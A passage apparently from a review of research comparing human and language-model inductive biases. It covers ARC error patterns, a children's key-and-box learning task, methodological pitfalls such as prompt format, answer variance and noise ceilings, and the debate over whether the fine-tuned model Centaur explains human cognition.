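I find this the most persuasive evidence of a difference in the study, because it doesn't depend on Gemini's programs. The similarities do depend on them, since the same kind of model edited the same correct programs for every learner and then labelled the results. That could make everybody's errors look more alike than they are. For example, if Gemini tends to account for wrong grids by changing an input, wrong features will be the most common error for both people and models.

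The direct comparisons also use little data. On the 56 shared tasks, people made only 144 reproduced errors and Qwen only 112. These tasks are unusual too, because even the strongest model sometimes failed them.

### Have machine errors become more systematic?

LeGris and colleagues think that the latest reasoning models make more systematic errors than earlier studies found. This is plausible, because errors in the more accurate settings fit the examples more often and are easier to classify. The weak models that Opiełka and colleagues studied often fell back on copying the test grid. In GPT-OSS, these copies made up 11.6% of wrong grids at low effort and 1.6% at high effort, compared with 8.6% for people.

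But the earlier studies used other methods. The 2024 comparison measured the distance between grids, and Mitchell and colleagues counted correct answers without sorting the errors. Nobody has reported applying the new procedure to the old answers from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Simple programs might reproduce some of them, in which case the difference between the studies would come more from the method than from the models. The share of errors that the procedure can reproduce doesn't show a trend towards more systematic errors either. It was highest for GPT-OSS at low effort (62.8%) and lowest for Qwen (51.5%).

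The original ARC tasks may not remain useful for comparing people's and models' errors, because the most capable models now solve nearly all of them and so make few mistakes. Researchers will need harder tasks, or tasks with several defensible answers, like the two that Opiełka and colleagues included.

### Children and a misleading lesson

An ARC answer shows only a solver's final result. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* follows mistakes as they happen, using data from 100 children aged 7 to 10. Each child had five minutes to open five locked boxes with 13 keys. Beforehand, they watched a video in which a teacher told them to match the key's colour to the box's and opened the red box with the red key. But the right key was the one whose number matched the number of shapes on the box. Colour worked only for the red box, which had one shape and whose red key had the number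 1. Children could see how many shapes a box had only by picking it up.

Sixty-six of the children opened all the boxes, but when the children then chose keys for four new boxes, only 15 consistently chose by number. Thirty still chose by colour, 28 chose by shape, one consistently chose a wrong number, and 26 followed no clear rule.

In the versions of the task with full information, the researchers had language models write a rule as a Python function, used the function to choose keys, and prompted the models to revise the rule when it failed. In another version, the models could also inspect a box. GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, always began with the teacher's colour rule, whereas 21 of the children first tried a key of another colour. When GPT-5.2 had to inspect the boxes to count the shapes, it tried a few keys, failed, and then inspected the boxes systematically. Thirty children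 never picked up a box, and 79 inspected boxes fewer than five times.

The children's and language models' wrong ideas also differed. When the language models failed to find the true rule, they usually combined two simple rules. One of GPT-5.2's final functions matched the number if the key had one and the colour if it didn't, so it still contained part of the teacher's lesson. The model that best described the children could also guess arbitrary pairings, such as this key for that box. The language models never proposed such pairings, or unusual but possible rules, for example that the number on the key must be odd and larger than the box's position in the row.

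The model with arbitrary pairings also allowed for children suspecting that the right key might sometimes fail. This suspicion seems reasonable, because half the children failed at least once to open a box with the right key, and children often tried the same key again immediately. Including the suspicion improved the model's account of how many boxes each child had opened over time, but didn't significantly improve predictions of which key a child would try next. The evidence for arbitrary guesses is therefore stronger than the evidence for doubts about the keys.

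GPT-5.2 and the children did slightly different tasks. GPT-5.2's prompt listed the numbers on the keys in a table, which draws attention to number, and set the goal of using as few attempts as possible. The children had a pile of metal keys and a time limit. The original experiment was published in 2024, so it may also have been in the models' training data. DeepSeek V3.2, a weaker model, never found the true rule even with full information, which suggests that recalling the published solution isn't easy.

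The researchers warn against treating the language-model version as a cognitive model of children. They suggest giving adults and models matched versions of the task and asking the adults to describe their ideas as they go. They could then compare those descriptions with the models' functions without using a third model to guess the rules.

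## How model and human choices are compared, and what distorts the comparison

In the locked-box task, GPT-5.2 read a table of numbers, while the children handled a pile of metal keys under a time limit. Differences like these can make a model look more or less humanlike than it is. Distortions can arise at any stage of a comparison, from the examples each side sees to the rival models researchers choose.

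Psychologists have long distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows on one occasion under particular constraints. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits the psychologist Chaz Firestone with arguing in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. Researchers can infer an inductive bias only from performance, so they have to rule out everything else that affects it.

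### Giving people and models the same evidence

In the "wudsy" task, people looked at coloured shapes, while language models read phrases such as "medium blue rectangle". The phrase gives the model the three features that the rules use, already separated. But a person may see at a glance that a set contains only one blue object, whereas the model has to compare several lines of text. This difference in format could make some rules easier for the model and others harder. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that describing the objects differently might have changed the scores.

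Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels over Symbols*, measured the effect of format directly, though with small neural networks trained for the purpose rather than with language models. The tasks tested memory, for example whether an object belongs to the same category as one shown earlier. Some networks received photographs, and others received a code listing each object's category, identity, position, rotation and size. The researchers chose code-based networks that were about as accurate as the photograph-based ones, but the photograph-based networks' answers still correlated better with people's, by about 0.2, and did so in all 18 task conditions. When the researchers fed photographs into the part of a network that had learned from codes, it resembled people about as closely as the photograph-based networks did, so most of the difference came from the input.

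Using pictures instead of text isn't a complete remedy, because models may misread them. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 language models on 258 published psychology experiments. Averaged across models, the R² with people's answers was 0.39 for experiments presented as text, 0.29 for images and 0.14 for video. Each format covered different experiments, so format may not explain the whole gap. A cleaner test would give some participants the text version of a picture task and see whether their answers move towards the model's.

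Language models also have a memory advantage, because their prompt contains every earlier example word for word. Piantadosi and colleagues reduced this advantage by leaving earlier sets on the participants' screens, but probably few people reread all of them before each answer.

Researchers also tend to give people instructions, practice and attention checks, but often test models without them. Wu and colleagues avoid this difference by writing each experiment's instructions, materials and questions in one file, which software uses to build both the participants' web page and the model's prompt. To check that the conversion hadn't spoiled the experiments, they had 521 new participants do 15 of them. The new participants' average answers matched the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Conversion errors therefore can't explain most of the model's shortfall,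 although Gemini was closer than the new participants to the original answers in three of the 15 experiments.

A published experiment may also be in a model's training data, and the Number Game appears in textbooks. A model that has memorized the hidden rule will do better than people, and one that has memorized the published human answers will match them without sharing people's preferences. Wu and colleagues tested for this by showing models the materials of 175 experiments and asking for the title of each paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. The closeness of a recalled title to the real one correlated only weakly with how well the model matched people (about 0.1, not significant). That is mildly reassuring, but a model could have memorized the results without the paper's title. New material is safer, though Ellis's two colour rules, which were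 new in 2023, have now been public for three years.

### Collecting answers

When participants click yes or no, the share who click yes estimates the probability of that answer. Researchers can get a comparable number from a model by reading the probability it gives to the token "yes", or by sampling many replies and finding the share that are "yes".

Asking a model for an answer and comparing the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers can give different results. A base model may be unable to answer in the required format and still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank argued more generally that the incidental demands of a test can hide what a small model can do. Similarly, in *CogBattery* (2026), models' stated confidence separated their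 right answers from their wrong ones less well than people's confidence did, but the models' token probabilities did so about as well as people's confidence.

Token probabilities are less useful for models that reason at length before answering. By the time such a model writes "yes", its reasoning has usually determined the answer, so the probability of "yes" is near 1 even if another run would have ended in "no". Researchers then have to sample complete replies and count how often each answer appears.

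Twenty replies from one model vary less than replies from 20 people, though. Wu and colleagues measured the spread of answers to each question over repeated runs. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human spread, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%. In an extreme case from the Number Game, only two of 11 people thought 41 was a likely next number after seeing 15, 39 and 35. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered ten times, and all 30 answers were yes, on the grounds that every number so far was odd.

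Several ways of making models' answers as varied as people's have fallen short. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports that raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token more random, hardly changed a model's ratings of sentences, even over the range from 0 to 2. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5 mini answered survey questions in the role of people with given characteristics, and its answers varied from run to run only about 12% as much as those of real people with the same characteristics. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) found that no combination of its 34 models matched the variety of human answers in a word-naming task. Letting Anthropic's models think first made their answers less varied.

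Wu and colleagues instead had each model estimate how a group of people would answer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on text experiments, this cut the typical distance to the human distribution from 0.29 to 0.11, where 0 is a perfect match. But a model can predict that people will be split over 41 and still put all its probability on one answer when answering for itself, so a good estimate isn't evidence that the model shares people's inductive bias.

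### Two verdicts on GPT-4

These choices can matter a lot. On the "wudsy" task, Ellis found GPT-4 well below people, while Loo and colleagues found it comparable to people on the same rules and objects.

| | Ellis | Loo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What GPT-4 had to do | Answer yes or no about one object | Label every object in the set, in a list |
| How the prompt showed earlier sets | Objects grouped into positives and negatives | Each object followed by its label, as if GPT-4 had written the labels itself |
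| Sample rules in the prompt | Three, all comparing objects with each other | None |
| Answers collected | Ten per object | One per object |
| Sets of objects used | The first 15 | All 25 |

Loo and colleagues suggest that the prompts may explain the disagreement, or that OpenAI may have updated GPT-4 between the two studies. The number of sets is a less likely cause. GPT-4 would look worse over 15 sets than over 25 if it caught up with people late in the task, but in Loo and colleagues' data it was closer to people over the whole task (0.764 against 0.774) than in the last quarter (0.813 against 0.835). Ellis's sample rules are a more plausible cause, since they could have led GPT-4 to look for comparisons between objects when the rule was as simple as "blue or small", but nobody has tested this.

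Loo and colleagues tried to repeat their own result in March 2025, using the same named version of GPT-4, and couldn't. Accuracy late in learning was still 0.987 on the simpler rules, but it fell from 0.737 to 0.693 on the quantified ones. They think OpenAI had probably changed the model without announcing it. GPT-4 also refused to answer more often than before, which supports this explanation. But because of the refusals, the researchers had rewritten the instructions to tell GPT-4 to describe its best guess at the rule before labelling. In 2024, having to state a rule had lowered its accuracy on quantified rules by about as much, so the new instructions could explain the drop as well as an update could. The fit isn't perfect, since stating a rule in 2024 had also hurt accuracy on the simpler rules. Researchers outside OpenAI can't settle the question because they don't have the 2024 model.

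The two studies disagree less about how closely GPT-4 resembles people. Loo and colleagues put GPT-4's R² in Ellis's study at about 0.42 and got about 0.48 in their own rerun. The studies collected and scored answers differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but in both, GPT-4 without tuning was a mediocre predictor of people's answers.

Much of the recent advice to psychologists concerns these problems. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) lists sensitivity to prompts among the main difficulties. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) warns that psychological testing of language models risks repeating psychology's own reproducibility crisis, and offers software that saves every setting of a test in a file so that others can rerun it. *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) notes that much behavioural research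 relies on closed models and suggests requiring researchers to justify their choice. Researchers can at least keep using the same version of an open model such as Gemma. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking a model against human answers for every new application.

The result still depends on the prompt, so researchers could write several reasonable prompts in advance, run them all and report the spread. If a model seems human-like with one wording but not with another, that should lower confidence in both results.

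### Choosing a measure

Accuracy is the easiest measure to compute, but two learners can be equally accurate and get different questions right. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) shows that this can happen even within one model. Adding irrelevant text to a prompt changed the model's answers to particular questions, but the changes could not be seen in its overall accuracy.

A better comparison looks at which items each side gets wrong. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure called error consistency for comparing people with computer vision models. It corrects the agreement between two learners for the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce. Bai and colleagues give it as

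$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_m p_h + (1-p_m)(1-p_h)$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of trials on which the model and the person are both right or both wrong, and $p_m$ and $p_h$ are their accuracies. Suppose both are right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of trials. If they actually agree on 74%, κ is 0.06 divided by 0.32, or about 0.19. Agreement on 74% of trials sounds high, but most of it is what any two learners with those accuracies would show.

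κ penalises a model that outperforms people. If the model is right 95% of the time and the person 80%, they agree most when the person also misses every item the model misses. Even then, they agree on only 85% of trials, against 77% by chance, and κ is 0.35. So a low κ may just mean that the model is better at the task. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) similarly found that some strong models were further from people's accuracy because they outperformed them. It also points out that a model and people can find the same sentences hard without having difficulty with them in the same way.

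Wu and colleagues argue that superhuman ability doesn't explain the low fit in their collection. Only 11 of their experiments reported accuracy, and on those Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.73 and people 0.79, with no significant difference. Gemini also fitted people better in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. This is consistent with the results on rule learning, where a version of Gemma that learned the rules too well was a poor fit to people. Greater accuracy tends to make a model more human-like until it reaches people's level, and less human-like after that.

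R² takes into account how often people give each answer, not just whether answers are right or wrong. Many studies compute it as the square of a correlation, which ignores scale and sign. Suppose people accept three numbers at rates of 90%, 50% and 10%. A model that gives these numbers probabilities of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 has an R² of 1, although it is nearly indifferent between them. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 also has an R² of 1, although its preferences are the reverse of people's. Reporting the sign of the correlation and the average distance between the model's probabilities and people's acceptance rates would reveal both problems.

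For saved abstractions, the natural measure is overlap, the number of helpers that both sides saved divided by the number that either saved. If a person saved five patterns, a model saved four and they share three, the overlap is three out of six, or 0.5. The count should match helpers by what they draw, because GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote two different functions for the same picture. Overlap also needs a chance level, as κ does, because two learners who save nearly everything will overlap a great deal. This is one reason library size distorted the Pattern Builder scores.

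### Averages that resemble nobody

All these measures can mislead when researchers apply them to a group's average. Suppose 20 people see the numbers 4, 8 and 16. Ten of them infer "even numbers" and ten infer "powers of two". When the experimenter asks about 6, 10 and 12, the first ten say yes to all three and the others say no, so the average for each number is 0.5. A model that randomly says yes to each number half the time fits these averages exactly.

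However, the model does not answer the way individual people do. Each of the 20 people gave the same answer for all three numbers, but the model does so in only a quarter of its runs. Researchers can see this difference only by comparing whole sets of answers, so the model has to answer all the questions in a single run. Ellis's GPT-4 baseline judged each object in a separate prompt, which made its answers independent of one another. A model that picked one rule at the start of each run, "even numbers" half the time and "powers of two" the other half, would match both the average answers and the individual ones.

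Ellis notes that modelling a population may be much harder than modelling one person, and may take more samples. A language model whose answers vary little is, if anything, more like one person taking the test repeatedly, so it makes more sense to compare it with individuals. Loo and colleagues did this for accuracy, comparing the models with randomly chosen participants. Researchers could do the same for patterns of errors by testing whether the model differs from a typical participant more than two participants differ from each other.

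### How much noise to allow for

Human averages are also noisy. If the true share of people who would say yes is $p$ and the researchers test $n$ people, the standard error of the measured share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With about 20 people per question, as in the "wudsy" task, the standard error of the measured human choice rate is at most 0.11, so a true rate of 0.5 will often come out as 0.4 or 0.6 and occasionally as 0.3 or 0.7. *SimBench* (2025) reports that the large Number Game dataset has about 10 answers for each of its 25,499 questions, so the standard error there is up to 0.16.

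Even a model that predicted the true rates exactly would not match the measured rates, because those include sampling error. The expected fit of such a model is the noise ceiling. For R², the ceiling is the variance of the true rates across questions divided by the sum of that variance and the average sampling variance. The table gives the ceiling for two hypothetical experiments.

| People per question | True rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 | True rates spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 |
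|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

An R² of 0.5 would be nearly perfect in the second experiment with 20 people, but poor in the first. Experiments on inductive bias often resemble the second because they use ambiguous questions, on which people with different priors disagree.

Researchers don't know the true rates, so they estimate the ceiling from the data. They split the participants at random into two halves, correlate the halves' averages across questions, and repeat this many times. If the typical correlation is $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula $2r/(1+r)$ estimates the reliability of the full sample. The highest expected correlation for a noise-free model is the square root of the reliability, so the ceiling for R² is the reliability. If $r$ is 0.8, the ceiling for R² is 0.89.

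Wu and colleagues use a slightly different measure, the square of the corrected correlation, which gives the fit that a second group of the same size would achieve. It is 0.93 for their text experiments, so a noise-free model could reach about 0.96. The best language model reached 0.59, and noise can't explain the gap.

A model can predict a group of people better than another group does without any special knowledge, because the other group's results contain sampling noise and the model's predictions don't. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a fine-tuned model predicted how strongly answers to survey questions differ by ideology. Its predictions correlated at 0.47 with the results from half the respondents, while the results from the two halves correlated with each other at only 0.35. Because the half being predicted is also noisy, even a perfect prediction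 would have reached only about 0.59, the square root of 0.35. A model can therefore agree with people better than they agree with each other and still fall short of a perfect prediction.

Sampling answers from a model also adds noise. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) therefore lowers the ceiling for the correlation to the square root of the product of the human and model reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the highest expected correlation is 0.85 and the highest R² is 0.72. More runs would reduce this noise, but they rarely change the result much when a model's answers hardly vary. Wu and colleagues raised the number of runs for Gemma 4 from 5 to 50, and its R² on text stayed at 0.48 or 0.49.

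Human judgments are more reliable when averaged over more participants, and the original Number Game study had eight participants. The ratings of meaning in *SCRIBE* (2026) would need about 14 people per item to reach a reliability of 0.90 if they judged the items out of context, and 25 to 29 if they judged them in context.

### Choosing rivals

Even a fit close to the ceiling means little unless we know how well a simpler explanation would fit. The weakest baseline, answering at random, reached an R² of 0.07 in Wu and colleagues' text experiments. Most models with any ability to answer the questions will beat that.

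A simplicity baseline is more demanding. Suppose people and a language model both do worse on longer rules. Their success rates will correlate, but people's success rates would also correlate with rule length alone. The language model adds something only if it predicts what length doesn't, such as which of two equally long rules people find harder. Loo and colleagues' copy of Gemma, tuned on correct labels, is a different kind of useful baseline.

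The most informative comparison is with a strong symbolic model given the same opportunities. A rival with far fewer parameters fitted to human answers, like GPT-4 in Ellis's comparison, may lose for that reason alone. It also helps to test both models on questions that weren't used to build either. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* did this for the Number Game by scoring its automatically written models only on responses to examples that none of its runs had tested.

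That study scored models by the probability they gave to people's actual answers, which heavily penalizes confident errors. On the question about 41, for example, two people said yes and nine said no. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 gets a log score of −41.5, while one that gives it 0.5 gets −7.6. The best possible score is −5.2, from a probability of 2/11. A language model that gives very high probability to the wrong answer on a few questions could therefore score worse than a crude symbolic model, even if its R² is higher.

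A comparison can also mislead when even the best-fitting model fits poorly. Bazigaran and Sohn found that the version of Tenenbaum's model closest to o1-mini, the one without a prior, was at a distance of 0.42 from its answers, while the best version for people came within 0.30 of theirs. None of the versions described o1-mini very well, so it is risky to conclude that o1-mini works like the closest one. The fitted preference for mathematical rules over intervals was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini. That small difference matters because a value of 1 rules out intervals altogether, and the model needs them to produce the gradual fall in people's ratings on either side of the examples.

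Researchers must choose which language model to test as well as which rival models to compare it with, and they often pick the newest language model. Among the open models that Wu and colleagues tested, larger ones fitted people better, but newer ones of the same size did no better on text or images. *CogBattery* found that larger models were not consistently closer to people. In the word-naming task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more varied and more human-like answers than Anthropic's later models. A study of one model can't show whether its result would hold for the next model, so a claim about what language models share with people needs tests of several models from different developers.

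## Whether predicting human choices explains them

Even if a comparison avoids all these distortions and a model's answers match people's, the model and the people may have different inductive biases, because different biases can lead to the same choices. For example, suppose two players of the Number Game consider only "even numbers" and "powers of two". The first has the 10 to 1 prior for even numbers from the earlier table and follows the size principle, so after seeing 16 this player favours even numbers by 1.2 to 1. The second ignores the size of the sets and has a prior of 1.2 to 1 for even numbers. Both give the number 6 a probability of 0.55, so no amount of data from people who have seen only 16 could show which player is more like them. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, though, the first player gives 6 a probability of 0.002, while the second still gives it 0.55.

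Sceptics think that most researchers who compare people with language models are in the same position as the researcher who has tested only 16. Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on psychology experiments, has drawn this criticism. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, told Cathleen O'Grady (2025) of *Science* that an analogue and a digital clock can agree on the time but work in completely different ways. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison between aeroplanes and birds. It uses the term "ascription fallacy" for applying a theory that explains people's behaviour to a machine merely because the machine behaves the same way.

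### How well Centaur predicts people

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) added adjustable parameters to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained these on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts containing 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments. Each transcript gives the instructions for one person's whole session, then describes in words what the person saw, chose and received on every trial. The model was trained to predict only the recorded choices, not the rest of the text. Most of the experiments concern learning and decisions, such as choosing between slot machines or lotteries, but some are about learning categories.

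The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on tasks that were not in the training data. One was a treasure hunt with magic carpets instead of spaceships, another was a game with three slot machines instead of two, and another used logic problems. The table converts the models' scores into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to people's actual choices.

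| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Treasure hunt with a new story | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Three slot machines | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Logic problems | 0.19 | 0.15 | None available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, but the comparison put those models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit a model to each participant separately, but here each specialised model had one set of parameters for everybody. On the new tasks, it kept the parameters from the most similar old experiment. With three slot machines, the specialised model did little better than guessing, which would score 0.33.

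Centaur, by contrast, had each person's earlier choices in its input, which can matter a lot. In a hypothetical lottery experiment, half the participants choose the safe option 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. A model with one set of parameters for everybody gives each choice a probability of 0.5. A model that infers each person's tendency from their first few choices gives later choices an average probability of about 0.72 (geometric mean), even if it ignores what the lotteries offer. It has learned that people have habits, but nothing about how they weigh risks.

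Binz and colleagues found signs in their own data that Centaur uses patterns across a person's answers. In two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and money later, Centaur did better than the estimated noise ceiling. Standard noise ceilings treat each answer as independent, so a model can exceed them by using these patterns. When Centaur had to predict each answer without the person's other answers, its score fell to about half the ceiling, level with the specialised models.

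### Did it learn a shortcut?

Xie and Zhu (2025) made this their main criticism in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They gave Centaur prompts that left out either the task description or the person's earlier choices. Centaur still beat specialised models without the task description, but on other tasks it did worse than those models when the prompt left out the earlier choices.

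Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts in three ways, using the four tasks on which Centaur had fitted people best. They removed the instructions, or removed everything except the list of choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, whatever else the text contained. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives the order as "Please choose option A", which is not what the experiment used.)

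Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, both when it was given no instructions and when it was given the misleading instruction. It outperformed them on two tasks when given only the list of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not understand the instructions.

The list-only result supports that conclusion better than the order to answer "J" does. After the order, the transcripts showed a participant pressing other keys as well. Centaur was trained to predict what such a person does next, and anybody predicting this participant would also have disregarded the order. Liu and Ding did not give the order to people, so nobody knows what human behaviour Centaur failed to match. Removing the instructions isn't a severe test either, because the transcript still gave the details of each trial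 and the points won. Centaur also did significantly better with the original prompts than with any of the altered ones, so it used some of what the researchers removed.

Live Science asked Binz and colleagues about these findings but received no reply before publication. Ding told the site that the study was not meant to deny Centaur's value. Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who was not involved in either study, thought that four tasks were too few to refute the wider programme but enough to shift the burden of proof.

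Nick Oh and Fernand Gobet have since run a larger test, in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 using Centaur's method and removed different parts of the prompt in 27 experiments. In the most informative condition, they kept the sentences and the person's choices but replaced the details with generic wording, so a line about a small white triangle would no longer identify the object. This destroyed 75.7% of what the models had learned from fine-tuning and pushed their predictions below chance. It would have made little difference if the models had relied only on earlier choices.

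Shuffling the trials also affected the models only where it should, in a task where each trial depended on the person's earlier responses and not in one with independent trials.

These results rule out the strongest version of the shortcut argument, at least for the smaller models. The altered prompts may have hurt performance partly because they resembled nothing in the training data, but unfamiliar prompts may also have lowered Centaur's scores in Liu and Ding's tests. The most likely interpretation of all three studies is that Centaur-style models use the details of a task when they have them and rely on a person's habits when they don't. Those habits probably account for much of the models' lead over specialised models.

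Oh and Gobet also found limits to what fine-tuning teaches. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Centaur's size, could match Centaur at predicting new people in familiar experiments. On 18 experiments outside the training data, only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, and the larger ones did best. In the original paper, Centaur did beat its own base model on new tasks, but it is a much larger model, and Oh and Gobet used a stricter test by comparing against the best base model of any size. For a psychologist interested in general human biases, predicting behavior on new tasks matters much more than predicting new people.

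### Leaving the model to act alone

All these scores measure how well a model predicts a person's next choice from their real previous choices. A model can do this well without being able to behave like a person. Suppose someone picks one slot machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then picks the other one 50 times. A model that always gives a 95% chance to the person's last choice mispredicts only one of the 99 choices after the first, and gives the person's choices a geometric mean probability of 0.92. Playing by itself, the model would switch machines about once every 20 turns, whether or not they were paying.

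Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur make its own choices in three tasks. In the first, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama, the model Centaur was fine-tuned from, predicted choices less well but adapted better to the swap. However, the "participants" in this task were simulated by a standard learning model, so the task compares Centaur with a theory of how people learn rather than with actual people.

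The second task used human data. Players saw a few results from two machines and then had either one free choice or six. People with six choices left try the less rewarding machine more often, because they have time to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues report that Centaur did not show this effect, and that it did not improve over the six choices, whereas people did.

This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play this game alone. It earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and seemed to seek out information about as much as they did. The two groups' findings about exploration contradict each other, perhaps because they measured it differently. The earnings don't add to the contradiction, since two players can earn the same number of points with different patterns of choices.

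The third task is the closest to rule learning. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a player must work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur, which was not trained on this test, made many more errors than people, both by sticking to the old rule and by failing to keep to the right one. A specialised model predicted people's choices better and behaved more like people.

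### A model without a theory

Bowers and his colleagues argue more broadly in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nobody has put Centaur through severe tests, meaning tests of the effects that matter for choosing between psychological theories. They do value Psych-101 as a resource. They also object that Centaur has none of the basic limits of a human mind. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (O'Grady, 2025) reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people can usually manage about seven. It would also give response times of one millisecond when prompted to.

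The digit test is the stronger example because Psych-101 includes a digit-span experiment, so Centaur was trained on human results for lists of ordinary length. It apparently learned those answers without learning that human memory has a limit. The response times are weaker evidence, because Centaur only wrote a number where the prompt called for one.

The last objection of Bowers and colleagues, which would stand even if Centaur passed all these tests, is that a successful prediction need not explain anything, and they see explanation as the main goal of cognitive science. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that the same method could model data from any kind of behaviour, including behaviour no human produced. On this view, Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition.

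Binz more or less agrees for now, telling The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". The original paper calls Centaur a step towards a unified theory and leaves turning it into one to future research. The remaining disagreement is whether a predictive model is a useful step towards such a theory. Oh and Gobet take a middle position, considering models like theirs poor theories but good estimates of the noise ceiling, at least for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

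### How far the objections reach

Some of these criticisms apply only to Centaur and similar models. A model can exploit a person's habits only if its prompt contains that person's earlier choices. The Gemma model tuned on rule-learning answers was given the correct labels instead, and GPT-5.2 was given no human choices in the Pattern Builder Task. Both were also tested acting alone, which is the kind of test Centaur struggled with.

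Every language model shares Centaur's advantage in memory. This advantage matters most in experiments where people forget or lose track, as in card sorting, and less when only a few examples are shown.

The objection that different mechanisms can produce the same choices applies to all language models and to other cognitive models. Da Pelo and colleagues give an example from the treasure-hunt task. Language models that were not trained on the task, and only looked up information about its structure, fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. If several quite different systems fit equally well, we can't tell from the fit which of them works like a person. The programs fitted to people's ARC errors have the same weakness.

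Prediction is still useful despite this objection. A theory of human inductive bias that predicts people's choices badly is probably wrong, and a model that predicts them well can reveal what the theory has missed.

### Using a black box to improve a readable theory

Binz and colleagues showed how this might work in an experiment where people chose between two products. Four experts, who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, had each approved or rejected each product. They first had DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before answering, describe how the participants seemed to decide. It suggested, among other things, that people chose the product with more approvals and, in a tie, followed the most reliable expert.

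The researchers turned this into a small model and scored it with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), on which a lower score is better and every extra parameter costs something. The suggested rule scored 181.7, better than the three strategies in the original study, but Centaur scored 72.5. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, a method called scientific regret minimisation. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer approvals, but a more reliable expert had approved it. This suggested that people combine the two considerations:

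$$P(A) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\,[\sigma\, w_{\text{best}} \cdot x_A + (1-\sigma)\, w_{\text{equal}} \cdot x_A]\bigr)$$

Here $x_A$ lists the four ratings of product A as ones and zeros. The weights $w_{\text{best}}$ are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which favour the most reliable expert, and $w_{\text{equal}}$ gives every expert a weight of 1. The parameter $\sigma$ sets the balance between the two, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the person chooses the product with the higher weighted score. Suppose the first and fourth experts approve product A, and the second, third and fourth approve product B. Then $w_{\text{equal}}$ favours B by 3 to 2, and $w_{\text{best}}$ favours A by 1.125 to 0.875. The model predicts that a person will lean towards A if $\sigma$ is above 0.8.

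The new model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and anyone can read it. The evidence for it is thin, though. The experiment had fewer than 100 participants, and the researchers used only those in the test set, probably about ten people. They also wrote the improved model after looking at the choices on which they scored it. Centaur's part was arguably modest, because a psychologist might have noticed the same pattern by listing the choices that the first rule got wrong. Its predictions helped the researchers separate the errors that were predictable in principle from those that were probably noise.

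### Language models that write theories

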